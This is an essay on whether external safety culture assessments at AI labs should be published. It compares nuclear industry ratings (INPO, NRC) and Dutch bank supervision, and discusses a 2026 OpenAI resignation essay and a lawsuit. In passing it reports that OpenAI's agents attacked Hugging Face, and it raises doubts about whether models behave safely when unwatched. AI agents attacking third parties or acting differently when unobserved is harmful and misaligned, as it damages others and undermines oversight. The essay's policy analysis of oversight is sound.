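# Should external assessments of safety culture at AI labs be published or kept confidential?

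## What is an external assessment of safety culture, and what could be published from it?

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost or a launch date. In an external assessment of safety culture, people from outside the organisation examine those values and habits. They survey the staff, interview some of them, watch them at work, read internal documents and write up their findings. American nuclear plants have had such assessments for more than twenty years, and banks and hospitals have their own versions.

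Somebody then has to decide who can read the results. The usual argument for keeping them private is that staff and managers will be more candid with an assessor, including about unflattering facts. People who favour publishing usually argue that it makes an organisation accountable to outsiders, who can penalise it if its answers are poor. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice.

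### What safety culture means

American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to hold one another to common standards. Its *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) defines nuclear safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" resulting from "a collective commitment ...", to protect people and the environment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, uses the same definition in its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*.

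Health care uses a looser definition. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which publishes a widely used staff survey for hospitals, describes patient safety culture as the extent to which an organisation's culture supports and promotes patient safety. INPO's definition is more useful to an assessor because it mentions competing goals. Almost every organisation supports safety when it doesn't conflict with other goals. The culture is easier to see when safety requires keeping a reactor offline for another week or delaying a model launch.

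INPO breaks its definition into ten traits, each with more specific attributes, some of them demanding. Staff must establish that an action is safe before they take it, rather than go ahead because nobody has shown it to be unsafe. A plant also needs a confidential channel for safety concerns that is outside line managers' control. Staff should be candid with auditors and regulators as well as with each other.

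That last attribute makes culture awkward to assess, because the assessor relies on people's candour for evidence while also trying to measure it. People who are afraid to bring bad news to their managers are probably afraid to bring it to a visiting team too, so a survey may make a bad plant's culture look better than it is.

INPO cares about safety culture because of past events: Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), the discovery of a damaged reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio (2002) and Fukushima (2011). INPO finds that in each case problems had crept in over time, often because of the plant's culture, and no one had recognised and resolved them. This is plausible, but it is much easier to find a bad culture behind an accident after the fact than to show that a poor score today predicts an accident.

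### How an assessment works

*Fostering a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2009), a draft guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, describes the procedure almost day by day. Before the visit, an automated survey goes to everyone on the site, and the team can split the answers by department and by level in the organisation. The team also reads documents in advance. On the Sunday before the assessment, it meets to review the survey results and choose which areas to probe in the interviews.

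From Monday the members work in pairs. They interview people singly and in groups, using standard questions that follow INPO's principles, and they observe activities around the plant. They usually talk to craft workers and other non-managers before they talk to managers. Administrative staff enter the interview scores into a database as the week goes on, so weak areas become visible at once and the team can schedule extra interviews there. Senior managers get a briefing on Thursday evening, the team closes the visit on Friday, and its leader sends a written report about a month later. (A comparable team at an AI lab would presumably read incident logs and launch approvals, and would want to sit in on the meeting where managers decide whether a model ships.)

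The report consists of findings and recommendations. Each finding is a written conclusion about one strength or weakness. Some assessors also sum up the findings in a rating, which can be a grade or a number. INPO rates each American nuclear plant and keeps the rating confidential. The assessed organisation then writes a response. A nuclear plant enters the weaknesses in its corrective action program, which tracks faults until they are resolved, although managers may handle a few sensitive matters outside it.

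Safety culture assessments vary in how external they are. In the Nuclear Energy Institute's scheme, a self-assessment normally has a team of eight, half of them from the site. An "independent" assessment has nobody from the site, but up to half the team may work elsewhere in the same company. Only a third-party assessment draws its whole team from outside the company. It also requires a behavioural scientist and will probably last two weeks instead of one. At the time of the draft, the NRC required a third-party assessment of plants in the second-worst band of its performance scheme. Even then, the team leader came from another utility, and so from within the industry.

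### Diagnosis and judgement

People want an assessment both to diagnose an organisation's weaknesses, so that it can repair them, and to judge whether outsiders should trust it. The same interviews can be used for both purposes, which would be cheaper, but an assessment that is good for one tends to be worse for the other.

The most familiar reason is incentives. Suppose an engineer believes that her testing team never has enough time. If the assessment is purely diagnostic, saying so could get her team more time. If the same remark can lower a public grade, it may embarrass her manager, lose her employer a customer and give a competitor something to quote. That gives her a reason to soften the remark, and her manager a reason to ask her to before the interview.

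Sampling also matters, though it gets less attention. The nuclear teams add interviews wherever early scores look bad, and the site vice president can ask them to concentrate on particular concerns. This is sensible when the aim is to fix problems, but it makes plants harder to compare, since a team that spends its last two days in the maintenance department will find more wrong with maintenance than a team at another plant that did not look there.

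Plant managers and outsiders also want different things from an assessment. The Nuclear Energy Institute concedes that nobody can measure culture directly and that some subjectivity is unavoidable. INPO places every plant on a continuum and advises leaders to follow trends rather than absolute values. Trends are very useful to a plant manager, but an outsider deciding whether to trust the plant wants the absolute value or, failing that, a ranking. Those are the least reliable parts of the measurement.

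The two uses can still be compatible. An organisation can ignore a private diagnosis, and outside pressure may then be what gets the problems fixed. INPO itself thinks that leaders who see culture as a continuum become comfortable discussing it with outside groups such as regulators. But a regulator who knows the plant is likely to be fairly forgiving of a nuanced finding, and managers may not be as comfortable with a newspaper reporting it.

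### What to disclose, to whom and when

An assessment produces several things, and an organisation could decide separately whether to publish each one or keep it confidential.

| What someone could disclose | What an outsider learns | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| That an assessment took place | The organisation let somebody look | Almost nothing |
| Scope and method | Which teams and questions the assessors covered, and which they left out | Little, unless the scope points to a secret project |
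| Rating | How the organisation compares with others or with its own past | Its reputation, with no explanation attached |
| Findings | Which strengths and weaknesses the assessors saw | Its reputation, and sometimes the people behind a finding |
| Evidence | Whether the findings follow from what the assessors heard and read | Sources, trade secrets, security weaknesses |
| The organisation's response | What it has promised to fix, and by when | Its missed deadlines |

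Some of these are of little use on their own. Announcing only that an assessment took place is close to advertising. If a lab publishes its response plan without the findings, readers can't tell whether the plan addresses the worst problem or the easiest one.

The audience is a separate choice, and each audience can use the findings differently. A board of directors can replace a manager. Staff can check whether the findings match what they told the assessors. Peer companies can copy a fix, an insurer can raise the premium, and a regulator can order changes. The public includes customers, investors and voters, who can take their money or votes elsewhere but mostly cannot interpret a technical finding without help.

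The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft gives different audiences different levels of access. The site's leaders see everything. They must tell the workforce their conclusions and planned actions, and they tell the public "if appropriate". The raw data and full reports stay on site, where Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff can read them. The NRC informs the public through its inspection reports, assessment letters and public meetings, so people who live near a plant can read the regulator's opinion of it but not necessarily the culture assessment.

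The assessor must also decide when to publish. It could publish at once, after the organisation has had a chance to correct factual errors, or after the organisation has fixed the fault. For example, disclosing that a door does not lock is dangerous only until the lock is replaced. An assessor could also withhold a finding and publish it only if the organisation misses a deadline for fixing it, which is known as conditional publication. With six things to disclose and six audiences, there are 36 decisions to make even before considering timing.

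Confidentiality also comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. Source confidentiality is a promise not to reveal who told the assessor something. Finding confidentiality is a promise not to publish a conclusion about a named lab, even though the lab's board may read it. For example, if a researcher tells an assessor that her manager asked her to sign off a safety test she had not finished, the assessor can publish the finding that staff felt pressure to sign off unfinished tests without revealing who reported it. The argument for protecting the researcher is strong, but it is not by itself a reason to withhold the finding about the lab.

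Publishing findings makes it harder to keep sources confidential. If a source works on a testing team of four people, her manager can probably guess who talked. The assessor can describe a larger group or leave out the detail that identifies her, but either change makes the finding vaguer.

### Why the question has reached AI labs

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. According to Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he argued that a culture built around rapid development makes failures more likely. Robinson writes, in passages reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports on 12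 frontier launches.

Robinson says OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. Robinson accepts that some failures are inevitable under this method, but he objects that each failure does more harm as the systems become more capable. One of his examples is the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

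The former OpenAI employee concludes that "frontier labs need to run like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough redundancy and slow, careful planning that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that OpenAI and other labs currently operate with "far less redundancy and rigor than this". He adds that, as far as he knows, none of the colleagues he met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

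Robinson asks for two changes. Labs should draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and they should not build much more capable models until there is new science on whether models behave safely when nobody is watching. The nuclear comparison is limited on the second point, because reactor operators understand most of what can go wrong with a reactor, whereas Robinson says of alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) that "we don't know how". An assessor could find out whether a lab insists on evidence of safety before it proceeds, but could not supply that evidence if the science does not exist.

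OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that the company also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch problematic behaviour earlier in training. This is a reasonable answer to a slightly different complaint, because OpenAI lists decisions and controls, while Robinson is talking about the habits of the people responsible for them. Both accounts could be true, since a company can halt a training run after an incident and still rush its ordinary work.

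People inside OpenAI disagree too. Among the reactions that thezvi collected, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique substantial and correct, while another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment (the company's name for releasing early and learning from use) as a massive success. Outsiders have little evidence beyond one man's resignation essay, a spokesperson's statement and some posts. A survey of the whole staff, supported by interviews, would be much better evidence of whose account describes what is normal at the company.

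Staff may not speak freely to an assessor. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what Mint describes as policy violations involving sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute how the company handled this and write that it has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but if they are even partly right, OpenAI staff are already less willing to speak openly, for reasons other than a public culture assessment. Staff in that position fear their employer more than they fear a published report, so confidentiality for sources would help them far more than confidentiality for findings.

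In November the state of California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, which is nearly the opposite of INPO's definition of safety culture. OpenAI has since let in four embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab for a period. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, not the culture that Robinson and Bonta complain about.

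## How do the confidential ratings of American nuclear plants work?

Two organizations assess the safety of the nuclear plants that Robinson wants AI labs to imitate. The NRC publishes its assessments, while INPO keeps its grades private.

INPO's founders were reacting to the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. Better sharing of information might have prevented it. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes on his blog that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had had essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. A shift supervisor there worked out what was happening and saved the reactor, but nobody passed the lesson on to other plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study based on well over one hundred interviews, describes safety practice before the accident as appalling, with each utility behaving like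 an "island unto itself".

The presidential commission on the accident called for strict federal standards and said the industry must also set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO. Much of what outsiders know about its methods comes from the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A chapter of that commission's report, *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), examines INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

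### From the visit to the grade

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. In 2011 there were 66 sites with 104 reactors. Each team has about 20 people, of whom roughly a third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other utilities who join for that one visit.

An evaluation takes five or six weeks, according to the spill commission. The team spends two weeks analysing data that the plant has sent in advance and two weeks on site. It then spends a week reviewing its notes and writing the report, and perhaps another going through the results with INPO's president. On site, the evaluators watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, when the timing allows, observe a real startup or shutdown. They do not use a checklist, because INPO thinks checklists encourage people to tick boxes.

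INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists safety culture as one of the subjects its teams evaluate, alongside others such as maintenance, chemistry, training and equipment reliability. The team includes its view of the culture in a summary on the organisation's effectiveness, and discusses it with the utility's chief executive at the end of the visit. The team often gives its more intuitive impressions only in that conversation, even with a promise that no outsider will read the written report.

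The final written report includes the utility's specific commitments, and the next team checks whether the fixes worked. If a lesson would help other plants, INPO posts it on a private website after removing the plant's name.

INPO began visiting plants before it began grading them. In 1983 it gave each chief executive a set of indicators for each plant, including a judgement of the plant's overall performance. INPO's board then decided that the chief executive should hear such a judgement privately after every evaluation. The judgement eventually became a number from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). Around 2011, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. No plant had received a 5, which triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

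INPO notes that the number of plants in the top two grades has stayed fairly constant while its standards have risen, so a plant that doesn't improve will see its grade fall. Grading this way suits managers who want to know how they compare with the best current practice, but it would confuse a member of the public, who might see that a plant got a 2 in both 1990 and 2007 and conclude that nothing had improved.

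INPO has since begun to monitor stations more closely between visits. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that all its stations now report the same data and that INPO sorts the stations into four categories. Just under 70 percent are in the category that needs the least attention from INPO, and it wants 90 percent there by 2030.

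### Who learns the grade

INPO holds a conference for chief executives each year, usually in November. Its president takes the heads of the utilities (there were 26 in 2011) into a private room and tells them the grade of every site. Anyone whose site has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Those with poor grades usually describe what they are doing about the causes, and other companies may offer to lend them staff. At the dinner afterwards, in front of all the guests, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

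The grades are kept secret from the public, but not from the people whose professional opinion a utility boss is likely to care about most. Everyone in that room knows what a 4 means, so a bad grade is embarrassing there in a way that it might not be in a newspaper, where a spokesperson could explain it away.

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers plant damage, decontamination and the cost of power interruptions, also sees the grades. Its staff can read them at INPO's office but get no copies, and it charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. The spill commission calls this financial incentive tremendous but doesn't say how large the discount is. The threat of losing cover is probably more powerful. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no member has ever tried to do the latter. INPO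 can suspend a member that refuses to respond to its concerns, though by 2007 it had never done so.

The regulator, the NRC, has limited access to INPO's findings. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. NRC inspectors stationed at the plants can also read INPO's reports there. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the rules in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Inspectors had to read each report promptly and compare it with the NRC's own results. They could not keep it, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. If a report raised an urgent safety question, they could ask the utility how it was responding.

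### Why secrecy is said to work

INPO officials gave the General Accounting Office several reasons for not publishing their reports. The reports measure plants against a standard of excellence and concentrate on where they fall short, so a report on a decent plant could look like a list of failures. The officials also said that publication would make staff and utilities less open with evaluators. A utility that had to answer to the public would become defensive, and might aim to meet the legal requirements instead of exceeding them. INPO itself would start to look like a regulator.

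Publishing evaluations could lead plants to aim lower even if nobody hides anything. Suppose a plant sets itself a maintenance target well above what the law requires and misses it by a little. A private evaluator can treat this as a good plant with some work to do. If the public sees only that the plant missed its target, the manager may choose an easier one next year. However, INPO was defending its own practice when it made these predictions, and it had not tested them by publishing its evaluations.

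Managers also need a reason to act on what they hear, because candour alone doesn't repair a plant. The main reason, which the title of Rees's book describes, is that after Three Mile Island the utilities realised any one of them could ruin the business for all. The reaction to the accident halted the industry's expansion in the United States for more than three decades. Devanney adds that the plants are in effect one another's insurers under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. A chief executive who hears that another company's plant is rated 4 therefore has his own company's money at stake. It is less clear that AI labs depend on one another in this way.

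The utilities can also judge each other's work. INPO borrows experienced people from its members and pays its permanent staff industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot match. An evaluator who runs a control room at another plant will be hard to fool and will bring ideas back to their own plant. Publishing the report would add little of this expertise.

Finally, the insurer and the regulator can impose penalties that INPO cannot. The spill commission insisted that an industry's self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it. Its investigation also describes a private culture assessment with much less support behind it. In March 2010, reviewers surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon at the request of Transocean, the rig's owner. They found the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management, but 46 percent of the crew members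 surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Transocean did not have to tell a meeting of rival drilling executives how it would respond. The well blew out on 20 April, killing 11 men. The case does not prove that a private finding is useless, because five weeks was too short a time to change a culture.

### Peach Bottom, where private pressure failed

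Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of INPO's authority. From December 1984, INPO's evaluators reported pervasive safety problems there. Some employees were asleep on the job. INPO was unhappy with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent more letters.

A chronology by Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a campaign group, gives some of the detail. An INPO study in December 1985 found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to John Everett, the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". He predicted that the staff's performance would not improve without a personal acknowledgement from Everett.

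Pate was right. On 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO's first reports, the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1987) that control room operators had repeatedly slept at work. That September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and told the company's executives that they could not restart the plant any time soon.

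Accounts differ on how much credit INPO deserves for the shutdown. The spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the order. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would operate the plant safely, because of issues that included inattentive operators. Both accounts could be true, since INPO may have alerted the NRC to problems that its inspectors then documented. Either way, the NRC stopped the reactors with a public, legally binding order after the plant's problems had persisted despite private letters.

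INPO did much better after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric needed a recovery plan that would satisfy the NRC, and INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" (TMIA, *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*). He also sent the company a critical letter on 11 January 1988. John Austin (1988) of Philadelphia Electric forwarded it to the NRC less than three weeks later, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues".

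Everett was chairman and chief executive of the Philadelphia Electric Company when he signed its *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* in February 1988. By a later NRC meeting on the plant's readiness, Joseph Paquette held both posts. Several top executives lost their jobs, which the Deepwater Horizon oil spill commission attributes to INPO's harsh criticism.

Other utilities learned that INPO could help end careers, which must have made its later private warnings more persuasive. But INPO got its way at Peach Bottom only after the reactors had been shut down, the regulator had publicly rebuked the company, and the regulator had a copy of INPO's letter. The case is good evidence for confidential peer review when a strong public regulator backs it, but rather poor evidence for using it alone.

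### What INPO knew about Davis-Besse

In 2002 staff at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that corrosion had eaten deep into the steel head of the reactor vessel. INPO's confidentiality rule covers the plant's earlier evaluations and grades, so it is very difficult for an outsider to check whether INPO's evaluators had noticed a weak safety culture there beforehand.

If no plant received a 5 after the late 1980s, as INPO's general disclosures about its grades indicate, Davis-Besse did not have one while its reactor vessel head was corroding. INPO reserves that grade for plants whose margin of safety is substantially reduced, which fairly describes a reactor with a badly corroded vessel head. The evaluators may have given the plant a 4 and warned its managers sternly, or they may have given it a 1. The first would be a failure to persuade the managers and the second a failure to detect the problem,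 and the public record of the grades does not distinguish between them.

INPO has been open about how it responded to the damage at Davis-Besse. It sent every plant a report on the event and the shortfalls in safety culture behind it. The report's recommendations included a case study for managers and regular self-assessments, and INPO's teams then checked each station's response. In 2003 INPO also began specialised visits to look for the kind of leak and acid corrosion that had caused the damage. The industry wrote down its principles for a strong safety culture in 2004, and INPO built them into its evaluation criteria in 2005.

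Public inspectors also miss problems. According to the General Accounting Office, an NRC team examined management controls at Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984 but did not detect the potential for the extensive equipment failures that disabled the plant's feedwater system soon afterwards. The NRC responded by designing inspections that also examined the hardware. Anyone could read about the mistake and judge whether the new inspections addressed it. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders have to trust that someone in the industry reviews its mistakes in the same way.

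### The court case over INPO's reports

INPO's documents would not have stayed confidential if anyone could get them from the government on request. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for INPO's reports on significant events at nuclear plants. INPO compiled these reports, which were separate from its grades and plant evaluations, from candid comments by plant employees. It gave them to the NRC on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent.

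The act exempts "confidential" commercial information but doesn't define the word. Since a 1974 case about concession holders in national parks, courts had asked whether disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In the INPO case, a trial judge applying this test twice ruled for secrecy, finding that disclosure would create antagonism and make the NRC less effective. An appeal panel reversed him both times, the second time in 1991, according to the Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

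The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and voted seven to four to protect the reports, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). The court kept the old test for information that the law requires a company to hand over, but held that information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not customarily make it public. The court reasoned that those required to supply information will continue to do so, while volunteers may stop cooperating if they cannot rely on confidentiality. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent.

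This ruling does not prove that publication destroys candour, although defenders of confidential assessment sometimes treat such rulings as proof. The court made a categorical rule, so someone who wants a volunteered document cannot win by showing that the plants would have kept volunteering information anyway. The judges relied on a sensible theory of how volunteers behave and did not need to measure whether nuclear workers behave that way.

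In 2019 the Supreme Court changed the test for everyone in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps. The majority rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm because the statute does not contain one. Commercial information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices, again including Ginsburg, would have kept a requirement to show some harm.

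The decision makes little difference to INPO, which keeps its reports private and has the NRC's agreement to protect them. It matters more for documents that companies must submit, because the companies no longer have to show that publication would hurt them competitively.

### What the public can read

Since 2000, the NRC has placed every operating reactor in one of five categories and published the result. Reactors in the top category get standard inspections, those further down get more, and those in the bottom category are shut down.

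*2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its top category for 2025 and five in the second. The year before, 85 of 94 were in the top category and nine in the second. The NRC also explains why reactors miss the top category. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, staff had not properly dealt with water in the oil system of an emergency generator. The two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee dropped out of the top category because the operator had failed to maintain a public address system.

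These results are reassuring, but they don't separate plants very well. About 95 percent of reactors had the NRC's top mark for 2025, whereas about 40 percent of plants had INPO's top grade around 2011. The two organisations measure different things, so this gap doesn't by itself show that public grades are lenient and private ones honest. The NRC assesses whether a plant meets its safety objectives, and it set the thresholds for many of its indicators so that about 95 percent of the industry would pass at any given time. INPO grades plants against the best practice it knows of. The NRC's mark might satisfy a nearby resident, but all five reasons for lower marks in 2025 concern equipment and its upkeep, so they tell her little about whether the staff feel able to report problems.

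INPO's secrecy has sometimes reduced what the NRC publishes. The General Accounting Office found about 12 cases in two years in which NRC staff had decided not to issue a public notice about a potential safety problem because INPO had already warned the plants. One concerned faulty settings on a type of relief valve. The public did not get INPO's warnings, and the auditors recommended that the NRC issue its own notices in such cases. They also found that in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO, a private organization, was doing similar work. By 1991, however, the auditors saw no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of its own inspections.

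### What the performance figures can tell us

American plants have improved greatly since INPO began. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that the median plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none by 2000. Over the same period, the share of its potential output that the median plant could deliver rose from 63 to 91 percent. According to INPO, radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates had each fallen by 2007 to about a seventh of their 1980s level.

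Those figures come from organisations that represent or belong to the utilities, but the changes are large and in things that are easy to count, so there is no good reason to doubt their direction. Their causes are much harder to establish. The Nuclear Energy Institute itself credits the utilities' own efforts, the NRC, INPO and a shift of regulation towards the most serious risks. Some of the change has little to do with safety. Devanney attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to INPO, but also much of it to demand catching up after the industry had built too many plants.

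Even a perfect estimate of INPO's effect would not give us the effect of secrecy. Every American nuclear operator has belonged to INPO since it started, and the same confidentiality rule applies to all of them. There are no similar plants with published INPO grades to compare them with, and no earlier period when INPO published its grades. The secrecy also came with visits by experienced peers, pressure from other chief executives and cheaper insurance. The plants may have improved because of the secrecy, or they might have improved just as much, or faster, if INPO had published a short summary of each evaluation.

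### Who controls INPO

INPO's board is made up of people from the companies it evaluates. In 2007, its 14 members were 12 utility chief executives and two presidents. Utilities also fund INPO through their dues. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether this conflict of interest compromises INPO's impartiality, and has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting plants rigorously enough.

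Devanney's objection is nearly the opposite. He thinks that INPO is far more effective than the NRC, but that the big utilities control it and don't want to help new competitors. He proposes that inspectors report directly to the insurers, who lose money if an inspector is too lenient.

INPO responds that its owners want it to be strict. Place told Gallier that the chief executives on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". This is believable for most of them most of the time, because an accident elsewhere would hurt them too. It is less convincing when many plants share a problem, such as an expensive inspection that they would all prefer to postpone. In that case, none of the executives has much reason to object to leniency, and outsiders can't detect it because they haven't seen the grades.

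INPO already limits the conflict in one part of its work. It evaluates plants' training programmes, but a separate board decides whether to accredit them. No more than two of the five people who sit on each case can come from utilities, and the NRC nominates some of the others. INPO could let a similar board see the plant grades and say publicly whether they were too generous, without publishing the grades themselves.

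## Why do bank supervisors keep findings on culture private, and what happens when they publish?

INPO is a private body whose members chose secrecy, but many bank supervisors, which are public authorities with legal powers, keep what they learn about a bank's culture just as private. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has described its method in unusual detail. It began supervising behaviour and culture at banks, insurers and pension funds after the 2008 financial crisis, when it decided that checking figures and procedures was not enough.

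### How DNB assesses a board

DNB mostly examines the people at the top of an institution. It picks institutions by risk, often because its ordinary supervisors have noticed something odd. DNB's 2015 book for supervisors elsewhere, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, describes a midsize firm that kept breaking rules despite a fine and a stronger risk department. The firm's supervisors at DNB asked for behavioural specialists because there was "something about the way these people behave" that they could not grasp.

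The specialists choose one strategic decision, such as a merger or a new product, and use the minutes and other papers to reconstruct how the board reached it. Each board member fills in a self-assessment, although some have instead sent a CV or a letter saying they did not understand the questions. The interviews matter most. Interviewers ask who did what and why, and look for differences between what people say and what they did. Two supervisors also sit in on a board meeting, where they note who speaks, how often, and how much room there is for disagreement. Alex Wynaendts, the chief executive of the insurer Aegon, told a Dutch magazine that within a few minutes it was "a totally normal meeting".

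The team accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it. Colleagues from outside the inspection, including some from the other Dutch financial supervisor, then challenge the findings. Finally, the team puts the institution in one of three categories. Red means the board cannot see its own problem and DNB will force quick changes if it has to. Orange means there are serious risks that have usually not yet caused major financial trouble. Green means DNB has no concerns. These categories are effectively ratings, but the public doesn't see them.

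DNB prefers to deliver its findings in a meeting with the board, because it thinks people rarely change their behaviour after reading an analysis. It tells the board what it expects and then monitors whether anything changes. The confidential reports could be severe. By 2015 DNB had carried out just over 50 assessments, and more than half of the boards had serious problems with their culture. Some board members lost their jobs.

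Institutions cannot refuse any of this, but DNB says that insiders do not reveal what is really going on until they trust the supervisor. This complicates the reasoning in the court case over INPO's reports, where the judges assumed that those who must supply information will go on supplying it. A supervisor can compel a bank to hand over its minutes much more easily than it can compel a director to admit that she is afraid of the chairman. DNB cites trust as its reason for not sharing supervisory information, and says it therefore "regrettably" cannot publish detailed case studies, even for other supervisors.

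### What the law allows

In 2011 and 2012 DNB assessed about 30 institutions. *Leading by example*, a DNB brochure from March 2013, says the findings on each institution "are and will remain confidential". DNB gave the public a general picture of the results instead.

DNB had little choice, because the EU's Capital Requirements Directive binds supervisors' staff to professional secrecy. They may disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form, so that nobody can identify an individual bank. There are exceptions for criminal cases and for some lawsuits after a bank has gone bankrupt. Supervisors may also publish the results of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe downturn.

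The stress-test exception casts doubt on the idea that the public cannot handle bad news about a named bank, because an estimate that a bank would run short of capital in a recession seems much more likely to frighten depositors than a finding that its chairman talks too much. A better reason for treating the two differently is that stress tests apply a common scenario to banks, whereas DNB tailors each culture examination to the institution.

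Dutch secrecy rules also limit what parliament can see. In 2008 the government spent large sums rescuing financial institutions, often without parliament's prior approval, and a parliamentary inquiry later asked to see the supervisors' information. The finance minister asked the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, whether members could read it in a closed room without making copies. The Council replied in Staatscourant's *Verzoek om voorlichting Raad van State* (2011) that institutions must be able to trust the supervisor with the information they are legally required to provide, so that they don't hesitate to provide all of it. National parliaments could ordinarily receive only aggregate information, but the Council was less certain that this limit applied to a formal inquiry.

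European judges have since limited this secrecy. In a June 2018 ruling on investment firms, the European Court of Justice (2018) held that information in a supervisor's file is confidential only if it is not public and disclosing it would probably harm the firm, a third party or the supervisory system's work. The court also said that business secrets generally lose their protection after five years. That September it added that supervisors may have to disclose confidential information for a person's legal defence or for a civil case, with national authorities and courts weighing the interests on each side.

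A recent finding about a dysfunctional board would probably still pass the June test, since publishing it would embarrass the bank and might make the next board less open. The case for secrecy is weaker for an old finding about directors who have all left. DNB promises that its findings "will remain" confidential, with no end date. A promise to keep them private for, say, ten years might have secured most of the same candour.

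### What DNB publishes instead

DNB publishes thematic reports on what it found across several institutions, without identifying any of them. The 2013 brochure has a table of faults, their consequences and better practices. One entry describes behaviour that a director may well recognise in a colleague. The chair lets everybody speak and then announces a decision that ignores what they said, which leads to passivity and mistrust.

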